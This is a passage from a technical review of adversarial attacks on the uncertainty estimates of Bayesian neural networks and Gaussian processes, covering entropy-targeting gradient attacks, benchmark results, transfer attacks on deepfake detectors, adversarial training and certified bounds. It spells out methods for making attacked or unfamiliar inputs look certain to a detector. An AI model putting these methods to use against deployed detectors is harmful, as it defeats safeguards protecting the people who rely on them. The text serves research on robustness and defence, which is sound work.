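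There is also a theoretical reason to doubt strong detection claims. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Tramèr that detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. Suppose a detector accepts every clean image and rejects any image altered by up to $\epsilon$ that the classifier would mislabel. If an attacker alters an image by at most $\epsilon/2$, a search of everything within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image will find one that the detector accepts, because the clean original is in range. Any accepted image the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the classifier labels it correctly.

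The search would take far too long to run, but it shows that a reliable detector at one perturbation size implies a robust classifier at half that size. Researchers have tried to build robust classifiers for over a decade, with limited success. A claim that dropout provides a reliable detector without special training therefore needs very good evidence.

### Did the attack target the uncertainty?

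Favourable results for uncertainty continued to appear in 2025, and the last item on the checklist is a quick way to judge them. In the study of landmine images, dropout uncertainty rose under FGSM and PGD, which in their standard form do not account for the uncertainty score. This result is therefore comparable to Carlini and Wagner's test with an attacker unaware of the defence. Dropout caught 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 in that test, but it failed against an attacker who knew about it.

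Two other studies from 2025 did not include an attacker. Raina and Schmah used unfamiliar images, and van der Lende and colleagues used distorted inputs. Their results provide little evidence about an attacker who can adjust the input until the uncertainty is low.

Evidential networks, which output a measure of their own uncertainty in a single pass, had an early test in 2018 against FGSM, an attack that doesn't target uncertainty. They belong to a family of models that predict a Dirichlet distribution over class probabilities. In 2021, Kopetzki and colleagues attacked models of this family, targeting both their accuracy and their ability to recognise unfamiliar inputs. Feng and colleagues list that ability among those that such attacks have broken.

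## Attacks aimed at the uncertainty itself

An attacker can lower or raise a Bayesian model's predictive entropy with the same gradient methods that change its predicted labels. In a 2024 benchmark, attacks made three common kinds of Bayesian neural network more certain about attacked images than about clean ones. A network trained with HMC resisted the attacks better, but on pictures of clothing, using its uncertainty to reject images worked no better than rejecting them at random. Attackers who can't see the model do less damage, though often still enough to make the uncertainty useless.

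### Entropy as a target

Predictive entropy is a differentiable function of the predicted probabilities, and these are differentiable functions of the input (almost everywhere, for a ReLU network). The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x H=-\sum_y \ln p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\,\nabla_x p(y\mid x,\mathcal D),\qquad \nabla_x p(y\mid x,\mathcal D)\approx\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_x p(y\mid x,\omega_t).$$

The attacker therefore needs only the gradients of $T$ sampled networks, which ordinary deep learning software computes. PGD can use the entropy gradient in place of the loss gradient, stepping against it to lower entropy or along it to raise entropy. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so the attacker doesn't have to know it.

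High initial entropy is not much of an obstacle to an attacker trying to lower it. In a two-class model with logit $z$ and probability $p$, the slope of the entropy with respect to $z$ is $-z\,p(1-p)$. At $z=1$ the entropy is 0.58 and the slope is −0.20, so the attacker looks for a change that increases the logit. Raising it to $z=3$ lowers the entropy to 0.19. The slope is zero at an exact tie, but a small random step to either side makes it nonzero.

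Raising the entropy of a very confident prediction can be harder for numerical reasons. At $z=10$ the slope of the entropy is only −0.0005, and with much larger logits it rounds to zero, so the attacker may have to rescale the logits during the search.

Predictive entropy is differentiable, so an attacker can use gradients to lower or raise it. Lowering it hides a misclassified or unfamiliar image from a detector, and raising it makes the system reject images it would have classified correctly. Switching to mutual information doesn't help the defender, because it is also differentiable and can't exceed the predictive entropy, so an attack that pushes entropy close to zero does the same to mutual information. Grosse and colleagues attacked the label and the uncertainty of Gaussian process classifiers together in 2018, but the main test on Bayesian neural networks came later.

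### The 2024 benchmark

Feng and colleagues attacked networks trained with HMC, MC dropout, mean-field variational inference and function-space variational inference, which compares the functions that networks compute instead of their weights. The attacker knew the whole model and could sample from its posterior. Each attack step averaged over 10 samples, and each final prediction averaged over 100.

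Feng and colleagues used two iterated attacks. Ordinary PGD takes 40 steps to reduce accuracy only. PGD+ takes 40 steps to reduce accuracy, then 40 more to lower the entropy while staying within the permitted range around the original image. PGD+ uses the network's own prediction in place of the true label. They chose two stages because this worked better than taking 80 steps to reduce accuracy or attacking a weighted sum of accuracy and uncertainty.

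Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked. The model rejected the images with the highest entropy, and Feng and colleagues measured its accuracy on the remaining images, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. They give 87.5 as the best possible score, 50 as the score for random rejection and 12.5 as the worst.

The two extremes are approximate because they assume that accuracy changes linearly with the share of images rejected. If a perfect detector rejects a share $r$ of all images, accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$ until it has rejected every attacked image. The exact average is then 84.7, and the corresponding worst score is 15.3. A score of 20 is therefore closer to a complete reversal than it is under the linear approximation.

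| Dataset | Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 87 | 63 | 60 |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 83 | 25 | 27 |
| MNIST | Mean-field variational | 75 | 35 | 20 |
| MNIST | Function-space variational | 89 | 39 | 18 |
| FashionMNIST | HMC | 76 | 48 | 41 |
| FashionMNIST | MC dropout | 75 | 32 | 29 |
| FashionMNIST | Mean-field variational | 62 | 31 | 25 |
| FashionMNIST | Function-space variational | 70 | 31 | 24 |
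| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77 | 23 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mean-field variational | 82 | 20 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Function-space variational | 85 | 21 | 20 |

The FGSM column helps explain the optimism of 2017. Rejecting uncertain images worked fairly well against this one-step attack, even with changes of 0.3 per pixel on MNIST. Some scores exceed 84.7 because FGSM left many labels unchanged. With the same networks and the same limit, dropout's score fell from 83 under FGSM to 25 under 40 steps of PGD.

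PGD caused most of the drop in scores, even though it does not target uncertainty. On MNIST, the extra stage made a large difference only to the two variational methods, and the dropout score rose slightly. PGD had presumably left little uncertainty to remove in the other methods.

HMC did best on both datasets where Feng and colleagues tried it, which suggests that a closer approximation to the posterior helps. Its scores of 63 and 60 on MNIST are above chance, so some of the signal survived. On FashionMNIST it scored 48 and 41, and random rejection would have been at least as good. The HMC network had only about 100,000 parameters, and nobody knows how HMC would do on a larger one.

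A defender could also question how well HMC explored the posterior. The appendix describes a short chain run on 10,000 training digits, with 100 samples discarded as burn-in and another 100 kept. But the network it produced was about 96% accurate, while the benchmark network reached 99.3%, so the description may not apply to the benchmark.

Log likelihood shows the same pattern. Feng and colleagues averaged it over the images the model kept, again across all rejection rates. These are the MNIST results for the small convolutional network. A uniform guess would score −2.30.

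| Inference method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | −1.5 | −4.1 | −4.5 |
| MC dropout | −1.7 | −10.4 | −10.0 |
| Mean-field variational | −2.5 | −8.8 | −10.8 |
| Function-space variational | −0.4 | −7.5 | −10.3 |

Under PGD, every method did worse than a uniform guess, although half of the test images were clean. On average, the HMC network correctly classified 63% of the images it kept under PGD, and a correctly classified image in a ten-class problem can't have a log-likelihood below −2.30. The misclassified images must therefore have averaged about −7 or lower, which corresponds to a probability of less than 0.1% for the true class. HMC's entropy caught some attacked digits, but the errors it missed were severe.

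The benchmark tested detection only at the standard perturbation limits. Feng and colleagues also measured accuracy under smaller perturbations, where they found that the Bayesian networks had no clear advantage and that results varied widely across random seeds and training settings. They leave detection under smaller perturbations to future work.

### Making unfamiliar images look familiar

Feng and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could disguise images from outside the training distribution. They mixed pictures of clothing in with MNIST digits, and photographs of house numbers in with CIFAR-10 photographs. A network trained on digits has no correct label for a shirt, so it should reject the image. The attack altered only the unfamiliar images, and only to lower their predictive entropy.

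Before the attack, the networks trained on MNIST scored about 84, close to perfect. Under PGD the score fell to 47 with HMC, 20 with dropout, 18 with mean-field variational inference and 15 with the function-space method. On CIFAR-10 all three approximate methods scored between 15.2 and 15.4, practically the worst possible, so a system that rejected its most uncertain inputs first would have rejected nearly all of the ordinary photographs before any of the perturbed images of house numbers.

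An unfamiliar image is easier to attack in one respect. To make a digit classifier misclassify a 7, the attack has to overcome the evidence for a 7. An image of a shirt has no correct digit, so the attack can raise the probability of whichever class is already most probable without overcoming such evidence.

Feng and colleagues also mention a 2022 attack by Zeng and colleagues that broke the detection of unfamiliar inputs in ensembles and in methods based on RBF kernels and Gaussian processes. RBF kernels have the strongest guarantees of uncertainty far from the training data, but an attacker can still move an input to a region where the model is confident.

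### Raising entropy as well as lowering it

*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) treats both directions as one problem. The attacker chooses a target distribution $\pi_A$ and looks for a permitted input $x'$ whose predictive distribution is as close to it as possible, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This amounts to minimising

$$-\sum_y \pi_A(y)\,\ln p(y\mid x',\mathcal D).$$

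A uniform target raises entropy, and a target that gives all the probability to one class $c$ lowers it. In the second case, the expression reduces to $-\ln p(c\mid x',\mathcal D)$, so lowering entropy this way is an ordinary targeted attack.

Calculating the gradient takes some care. The gradient of $-\ln p(y\mid x',\mathcal D)$ is a ratio of two averages over the posterior,

$$-\frac{\mathbb E_{p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)}[\nabla_{x'}\,p(y\mid x',\omega)]}{\mathbb E_{p(\omega\mid\mathcal D)}[p(y\mid x',\omega)]},$$

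and a ratio of sample averages is biased when there are few samples. With one sample at a time, it becomes the average gradient of the individual networks' losses, which is one of the mistakes that weakened earlier evaluations of Bayesian robustness.

The study removes the bias by writing the exact gradient as a rough estimate plus a series of corrections, each using twice as many posterior samples as the one before. At each step the attack picks a correction at random and divides it by the probability of picking it. This makes the estimate right on average, and the corrections that need the most samples are rarely computed.

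For the main classification test, the experimenters trained a small BNN on MNIST with variational inference. They then altered MNIST digits to raise the network's predictive entropy, and altered notMNIST images, which show the letters A to J, to lower it. No image could change by more than 0.5 in Euclidean distance, which is less than 0.02 per pixel when spread evenly over the image. Raising the entropy of the digits worked very well within that limit. Lowering the entropy of the letters was harder, but the attack still removed most of the entropy gap between letters and digits.

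The experimenters don't explain this asymmetry. A likely reason is that the network becomes uncertain about a digit once it is near a class boundary, and most digits have one nearby. A letter has to move well inside some digit's region before the network is confident about it. Feng and colleagues had less trouble lowering entropy, but they allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST.

Attacks that raise entropy deserve more attention than they usually get, because a detector that flags uncertain inputs has no defence against them. If an attacker makes thousands of ordinary inputs uncertain, people will have to check them all, or the operator will raise the threshold and let more genuine attacks through.

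Some uncertainty can't be moved much, though. In Bayesian linear regression with a known noise variance $\sigma^2$, the predictive variance is

$$x^\top\Lambda_n^{-1}x+\sigma^2,$$

where $\Lambda_n$ grows with the amount of data. The noise term doesn't depend on the input, so the attacker can only raise the first term, the epistemic part. Suppose the model has two independent inputs, a noise variance of 1 and 700 training points, each input having a variance of 1. To quadruple the predictive variance, the attacker would have to move about 46 units from the centre of the data. With ten training points, the distance is less than 6.

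More data doesn't always protect the model. When the experimenters made the two inputs strongly correlated, an attack could raise the variance even with 1,000 data points, because the data contained little information about inputs that break the correlation and the attacker could move the input in that direction.

### Changing the confidence and leaving the labels alone

An operator might notice an attack because accuracy suddenly drops. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that avoids this drop by leaving every predicted label unchanged. The attack makes the network less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong.

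The attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient of the confidence. If the step changes the label, the attacker halves the step size and tries again, up to 15 times. The attack needs less distortion than an ordinary one because the image never has to cross a decision boundary. Unlike PGD+, it requires the true labels or a good guess at them.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the error rate on the images a system accepts, averaged over all possible confidence thresholds. For one ordinary network, EfficientNet, the attack raised this rate from 6.9% to 55.3%, although the network still labelled 77.67% of all images correctly. The rate would be 55.8% if a network with that accuracy were more confident in all of its errors than in any of its correct answers, so the attack reversed the confidence ranking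 almost completely. Nearly all of the most confident 20% of the predictions were wrong. The attack changed each colour value by 0.0026 on average, which is less than one brightness level out of 256.

Galil and El-Yaniv compared two attacks on dropout networks, a direct one on the predictive entropy and an indirect one on a single network with dropout switched off. The direct attack did slightly more damage at the smallest perturbation sizes, but the indirect attack was clearly better at larger ones. Carlini and Wagner similarly evaded the dropout detector by ignoring the uncertainty score and fooling a few fixed networks. So an attacker doesn't necessarily need a good model of the posterior to control the uncertainty.

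### Attackers without access to the posterior

Most of these attackers know the weights or can draw samples from the posterior. A real attacker may only be able to send inputs and see labels. Galil and El-Yaniv simulated this case by computing the attack on substitute networks and querying the target only for its labels. The table gives the average error rate on accepted images, in percent. The last column gives the error rate a useless confidence score would produce, calculated from each network's overall error rate.

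| Target and confidence score | No attack | Limit of 0.005 | Limit of 0.05 | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet, softmax | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 | 22.3 |
| MobileNet, softmax | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 28.2 |
| MobileNet, dropout entropy | 9.5 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| VGG16, dropout entropy | 8.6 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 26.8 |
| Ensemble of five, different substitutes | 6.4 | 18.2 | 29.1 | 22.4 |
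| Ensemble of five, similar substitutes | 6.4 | 27.9 | 38.1 | 22.4 |

At the smaller limit, most of the confidence scores still ranked better than random. At the larger one, dropout entropy was about as good as random and the other scores were worse than random. Dropout was therefore somewhat more robust than a single softmax, and averaging 30 passes instead of 10 made no difference. Against the ensemble, substitutes with the same architecture as its members did far more damage than substitutes with other architectures, so its results depended heavily on what the attacker knew.

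*Evasion Attacks* tested how well an attacker with partial knowledge could attack a BNN that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker wanted to change the whole predictive distribution, including its spread. The attack was only slightly weaker when the attacker used the wrong architecture or only a third of the training data. It was also nearly as strong when the attacker knew only the seven most informative measurements, but much weaker when the attacker knew only the seven least informative ones.

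In the same study, secrecy protected a simple regression model's predictive variance. The attacker had a different dataset from the same source and assumed a different prior. Attacks on the mean prediction still worked for small changes, but no attack of any size raised the variance. Epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's training data, so an attacker with different data may search for it in the wrong directions. However, this is one small example with two inputs, and it concerns raising uncertainty, whereas an attacker trying to evade a detector wants to lower it.

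Kose, Rhodes and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Certainly a Deepfake?*, give an example closer to practical use. They trained Bayesian versions of deepfake detectors, which identify videos with synthetic or altered faces. They tested one, a BNN based on the standard image network ResNet-18, on videos from five face-manipulation methods. The attack used a ResNet-18 detector as the black-box model and apparently didn't require the BNN's posterior.

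The attack cut the BNN's accuracy from 90–97% to 0–3%. With two classes, this means the attack reversed almost every label, but accuracy doesn't measure how uncertain the network was. If the BNN gave the wrong class a probability of 51% every time, its accuracy would be 0% and its entropy would be close to the maximum. Kose and colleagues suggest that a system could demand extra checks when uncertainty is high. That would help only if the network is uncertain about attacked videos, and the 2024 benchmark gives little reason to expect this from an iterated attack.

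Feng and colleagues leave transfer attacks on BNNs an open question. They point out that some developers now build their priors from publicly available pretrained networks. An attacker could download the same network and use it as a substitute without seeing the posterior.

### Why a reliable detector would be surprising

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a reliable detector implies a robust classifier at half the perturbation size. He counts a model with a reject option as robust on an image if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every version within distance $\epsilon$. If a model achieves this on 90% of images, one can build a classifier without a reject option that is at least 90% accurate against every change of up to $\epsilon/2$. Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes,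 where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The converse also holds. A classifier that is robust at $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\epsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a point within $\epsilon/2$ of it with a different label. If an attacker moves a clean image by $\epsilon$ and the classifier mislabels the result, the point halfway between the two images is within $\epsilon/2$ of the clean one, so it still gets the correct label. That point is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered image and has a different label from it, so the detector rejects the altered image. A reject option can therefore double the perturbation size that a model withstands, but no more, unless heavy computation can make classifiers more robust.

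This gives a way to check published claims. On CIFAR-10, a detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255. The best such classifier known at the time, trained without extra data, reached about 79%. Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the state of the art. Most of the evaluations had used fixed attacks not adapted to the detector.

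Feinman and colleagues' combination of dropout uncertainty and feature density was among the 14. Its results on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 43% at a Euclidean distance of 1.35, compared with 36% for the best classifier. Raghuram and colleagues made a more extreme claim about MNIST digits changed by a distance of up to 8.9. That is much further than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

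The classifier implied by the reduction would be too slow to use, because it has to search around every rejected input. Tramèr argues that an implied breakthrough should still surprise us, because the known obstacle to robust classification is a shortage of data rather than computing power, and his construction uses no extra data. He grants that this is evidence, not proof. The reduction also requires a distance measure that satisfies the triangle inequality. It doesn't cover attacks that place a conspicuous patch on an image, because people usually measure a patch by the number of adjacent pixels changed, which doesn't satisfy that inequality.

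It also does not prove that entropy must fail to flag an attack whenever the network mislabels the image. A BNN could in principle mislabel most attacked images and still be uncertain about all of them. But anyone with such a network could use its uncertainty to build a classifier, though possibly a very slow one, that is robust to perturbations half as large.

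## Robust training and proven bounds

Training a Bayesian neural network (BNN) on attacked images makes it more accurate under attack, but there is much less evidence that its uncertainty becomes reliable. Mathematical proofs can put an upper bound on a model's confidence for all inputs close to a given image. For BNNs, these proofs cover small images and mostly perturbations smaller than the standard sizes.

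### Training a posterior on attacked images

In adversarial training, PGD searches for the permitted change to each training image that raises the loss most, and the network learns from the altered image with its original label. Feng and colleagues write that after nearly a decade of work, only adversarial training has produced robustness that holds at the standard perturbation sizes.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, combined adversarial training with variational inference. (They are a different team from the one behind SNGP.) Their method looks for the distribution over weights $q$ that maximises

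$$\sum_i \min_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathbb E_{\omega\sim q}\big[\ln p(y_i\mid x_i',\omega)\big]-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p).$$

The attacker picks one altered image $x_i'$ that most worsens predictions across the sampled networks, and training then adjusts $q$ so that networks drawn from $q$ classify the image correctly. The last term keeps $q$ close to the prior $p$.

An ordinary BNN was no more robust than a plain network in these tests. When both were trained adversarially, the BNN outperformed the plain network. On CIFAR-10, under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.035, accuracy was 45.4% for the BNN and 31.1% for the plain network, while their accuracies on clean images were almost equal.

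The attack in these tests drew one new network from $q$ at every PGD step, and Liu, Li and colleagues expected the noise to cancel over many steps. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, objected that the gradient of a single sampled network can point in an unrepresentative direction. For example, if a pixel's average gradient is 0.1 and the gradients of individual networks vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, one network's gradient has the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging over 40 networks raises this to 74%.

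Zimmermann averaged the gradients of several networks at each step and repeated the test on STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. He also retuned the plain network's adversarial training.

| Model and attack | Accuracy, changes up to 0.035 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, as first reported | 27.4% | 7.0% |
| Plain network, retuned | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, one network per step | 37.6% | 21.1% |
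| Adv-BNN, averaged gradients | 30.3% | 8.6% |
| Adv-BNN trained and tested with averaged gradients | 31.2% | 13.4% |

The BNN's reported lead of 10.2 points at 0.035 disappears. The better attack accounts for 7.3 points of the change, and the better-tuned plain network accounts for the rest. Liu, Li and colleagues had found that running PGD for 1,000 steps made little difference, but each step still used a single network.

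Training on the stronger attack recovered a small lead, which Zimmermann says may come from the choice of settings. His accuracy figures may still be too high, because he averaged the gradients of the individual losses, which is a weaker attack than using the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. He tested only one dataset because the published code for the others had problems. Both studies measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the BNN was uncertain about the images it got wrong.

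### Treating the attacker as random

*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) measures log likelihood. It represents the attacker as a random process that turns a clean input $x$ into an altered input $x'$. The probability distribution of $x'$ may depend on the model's weights. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect can spread the probability over several attacks.

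This leads to two defences. One works during training and replaces the usual likelihood with its average over possible attacks:

$$p(y\mid x,\omega)=\mathbb E_{x'\sim p(x'\mid x,\omega)}\big[p(y\mid x',\omega)\big].$$

The other leaves training unchanged and infers at test time which clean images could have produced the one received. It averages the predictions for stored training images, giving more weight to images that the attacker could easily have turned into the received one. With 100 stored images and five posterior samples, this raised the time per MNIST digit from 1.6 milliseconds to about 2.5 seconds.

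The experimenters tested a small convolutional BNN on MNIST with perturbations of Euclidean length 2, or about 0.07 per pixel if spread evenly. In the "mixed attacks" version, training used random noise 40% of the time and otherwise used one-step attacks on three targets, including entropy. In the "learned attacker" version, a second network learned to produce the perturbations. Each cell gives accuracy and average log likelihood.

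| Defence | Clean | 50-step PGD | Attack that raises entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96%, −0.12 | 6%, −16.33 | 89%, −0.41 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87%, −2.82 | 14%, −14.90 | 79%, −3.24 |
| Mixed attacks | 97%, −0.22 | 70%, −2.88 | 94%, −0.43 |
| Learned attacker | 96%, −0.38 | 60%, −4.64 | 93%, −0.81 |
| Test-time inference | 89%, −3.46 | 81%, −4.10 | 88%, −3.38 |

Training on mixed attacks greatly improved accuracy under PGD without reducing it on clean digits. But every model still had a worse log likelihood under PGD than a uniform guess (−2.30). A correctly classified digit can't have a log likelihood below −2.30, so the mixed-attack model must have averaged −4.2 or lower on the digits it misclassified, which corresponds to a probability of less than 1.5% for the true class.

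The defence looks less effective against the attack on entropy. The mixed-attack model kept more of its accuracy than the undefended one, but its log likelihood was no better (−0.43 against −0.41), even though its training had included such attacks.

The comparison with standard adversarial training is weak because that baseline was trained only on clean digits and one-step attacks. The baseline's log likelihood was worse than a uniform guess even on clean digits.

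A further test attacked uncertainty in both directions. It mixed MNIST digits with pictures of clothing, altering the digits to cause errors and raise their entropy, and the clothing to lower its entropy. Each model then rejected the half of the images with the highest entropy. The mixed-attack and learned-attacker models had the best accuracy on the remaining images at every attack strength. This is the most direct evidence that training can make uncertainty more useful under attack, though it comes from one pair of simple datasets and one rejection rate.

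The framework also did well on two regression tasks. When predicting wine quality, the undefended model's typical error rose from 0.75 to 15.2 under PGD, and its log likelihood fell from −1.2 to −149. If its predictions were roughly normal distributions of similar width, their standard deviation was only about 0.9, far smaller than the error. After training with the learned attacker, the error under PGD was 0.90 and the log likelihood was −1.3. When predicting the energy efficiency of buildings, training with mixed attacks improved log likelihood under PGD from −161 to −3.3.

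But on a third task, predicting California house prices, the mixed-attack model made larger errors under PGD than the undefended model (0.52 against 0.43).

### The dispute over the posterior

Feng and colleagues object that training on attacked images no longer approximates the original posterior, because the data change during training, as they do in Adv-BNN. They make a similar objection to methods that change the likelihood. They also cite Doan and colleagues, who observed in 2022 that direct adversarial training may make the posterior collapse onto one solution. Posterior samples would then agree almost everywhere, and mutual information would be close to zero on attacked images too.

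The 2025 framework offers a partial answer by assuming that each training label was generated from a hidden, attacked version of the image. Under this assumption, averaging over attacks is part of the model, and Bayes' rule gives what the researchers call a "robust posterior". They don't claim that it approximates the original posterior. They also prove that Ye and Zhu's Bayesian Adversarial Learning (2018) has no such justification, because no joint distribution is consistent with both its rule for updating the weights and its rule for generating attacks.

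The reply is less convincing for attacks that use the true label, as most training attacks do. Suppose an attacker can move the probability of class A anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. The likelihood under the worst attack is 0.6 if the label is A and 0.1 if it is B. These add up to 0.7, so they aren't a probability distribution over labels. The framework's formula avoids this by leaving the label out of the attack distribution, but its learned attacker takes the label as an input.

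In practice, the framework also replaces its likelihood with a simpler lower bound. The resulting training objective is close to Adv-BNN's, except that it averages over random attacks while Adv-BNN uses the worst attack. The disagreement therefore matters more for interpreting the uncertainty than for training the network. After ordinary Bayesian training, we can attribute epistemic uncertainty to the prior and the data, but after adversarial training it also depends on which attacks the defender anticipated. The entropy may still be a useful warning, but we can only establish that by testing it.

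### Proofs for Gaussian processes

Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, compute upper and lower bounds on a Gaussian process's class probabilities over a whole region of inputs. They first bound the latent mean and variance over the region, then use these bounds to bound the probabilities.

The earlier example with one training point, labelled +1, shows the calculation. An input one length scale away gets a probability of 0.68 for +1. Let the attacker move it by up to half a length scale, so that its distance from the training point lies between 0.5 and 1.5. The latent mean then lies between 0.32 and 0.87, and the variance between 0.23 and 0.90. The lowest mean with the highest variance gives a probability of

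$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.32}{\sqrt{1+0.90}}\right)=0.59,$$

and the highest mean with the lowest variance gives 0.78. No permitted change can therefore alter the label or push the probability above 0.78.

These limits are exact because both extremes occur at the ends of the interval. The lowest mean and the highest variance usually occur at different inputs, so combining them is too pessimistic. The algorithm therefore splits the region in two and bounds each part separately, until the limits are within a chosen tolerance of the true values. Patanè and colleagues prove that it always finishes. Blaas and colleagues note that, in the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions the attacker can change. Splitting each dimension once gives 1,024 regions for ten pixels and about $10^{236}$ for all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit.

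The experiments therefore used a two-dimensional dataset, a spam dataset, and selected features of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images from two or three classes. Models with a more accurate posterior approximation were more robust. This agrees with the 2024 benchmark of BNNs, in which HMC's uncertainty was the most robust.

### Proofs for Bayesian neural networks

Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, use a cheaper method called interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel with a range and carries the ranges through the network. If a layer's inputs have midpoints $\mu$ and half-widths $r$, its outputs before the activation function have midpoints and half-widths

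$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

Suppose two pixels have values 0.6 and 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.1 in either direction. A hidden ReLU unit that adds them has a range of 0.8 to 1.2, and another that subtracts the second pixel from the first has a range of 0 to 0.4. If the logit is twice the first unit minus twice the second, the method gives the logit a range of 0.8 to 2.4, which corresponds to a probability between 0.69 and 0.92.

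The true range of the logit is only 1.2 to 2.0, because the two units can't reach those extremes at the same time. The method ignores dependencies between units, so its bounds are valid but too wide, and the excess can grow over many layers.

Averaging the limits of the sampled networks gives limits for a BNN. If a second network has limits of 0.61 and 0.86, the averaged probability lies between 0.65 and 0.89, but this holds only for the networks drawn. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) instead computes limits over boxes of weights and combines them using the posterior probability of each box. If the boxes contain 80% of the posterior and every network in them gives a class a probability of at most 0.9, the average could still reach 0.92, because networks in the remaining 20% might give that class a probability of 1.

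Wicker and colleagues also used interval bounds during training. Their likelihood combines the probability of the correct label on the clean image with a lower bound on that probability over the whole neighbourhood of the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the method proves that no permitted change causes an error.

| Dataset | Pixel values | Certified change per pixel | Best certified accuracy | Standard attack size |
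|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 75% | 0.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 73% | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1/255 | 50% | 8/255 |

Robust training doubled the change that could be certified, compared with ordinary Bayesian training. Uncertainty on unfamiliar images was also better, but this comparison was qualitative and included no images altered to look familiar.

Feng and colleagues found errors in the code for the accompanying attacks. They report that correcting them would lower an HMC network's accuracy on FashionMNIST from 40% to about 6%. A valid proof doesn't rely on any attack, so these errors don't affect the certified figures.

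### From a bound on probability to a bound on entropy

A cap on the largest class probability guarantees a minimum entropy. If no class can exceed $c$, and $c$ is at least one half, the least uncertain prediction gives $c$ to one class and the rest to another. The entropy is therefore at least

$$-c\ln c-(1-c)\ln(1-c).$$

A cap of 0.6 guarantees an entropy of at least 0.67, a cap of 0.9 guarantees 0.32, and a cap of 0.99 guarantees only 0.05, which is too low to be a useful warning. The cap of 0.78 in the Gaussian process example guarantees an entropy of about 0.52 anywhere in the interval. A cap guarantees nothing about mutual information, because all the posterior samples could make the same uncertain prediction.

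Limiting the probability of each wrong class is enough to rule out confident errors. Suppose no wrong class can exceed 0.6 anywhere in the neighbourhood of a clean image. If an attack changes the label, a wrong class has the largest probability, so no class exceeds 0.6 and the entropy is at least 0.67. The model can still be arbitrarily confident in the right answer. But proving this limit for most images at the standard perturbation sizes would be difficult, since Tramèr's result implies that such a model would yield a robust classifier at half the perturbation size.

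An ordinary robustness proof often supplies the opposite limit, a minimum probability for the correct class, which protects against attacks that raise entropy. If the correct class in a ten-class problem keeps a probability of at least 0.9 for every permitted version of an image, the entropy can't exceed 0.55. A system that rejects predictions with entropy above 0.6 would accept all of those versions. It would also reject every permitted version of an unfamiliar image for which no class probability can exceed 0.6.

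The tools for both limits exist, but Patanè and colleagues define robustness as an unchanged label, and Wicker and colleagues' certified accuracy also concerns only labels.

### Larger models

None of these experiments tested attacks on a Bayesian last layer or a Bayesian adapter (a small set of added weights) on a large pretrained model. The certified networks handle images no larger than CIFAR-10's. Adv-BNN used larger photographs, up to 96 by 96 pixels, but had no certificates.

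Feature collapse would still be a problem for a Bayesian last layer in a model of any size. A more accurate posterior over that layer's weights can't separate two images with the same features, so any protection has to come from the layers below.
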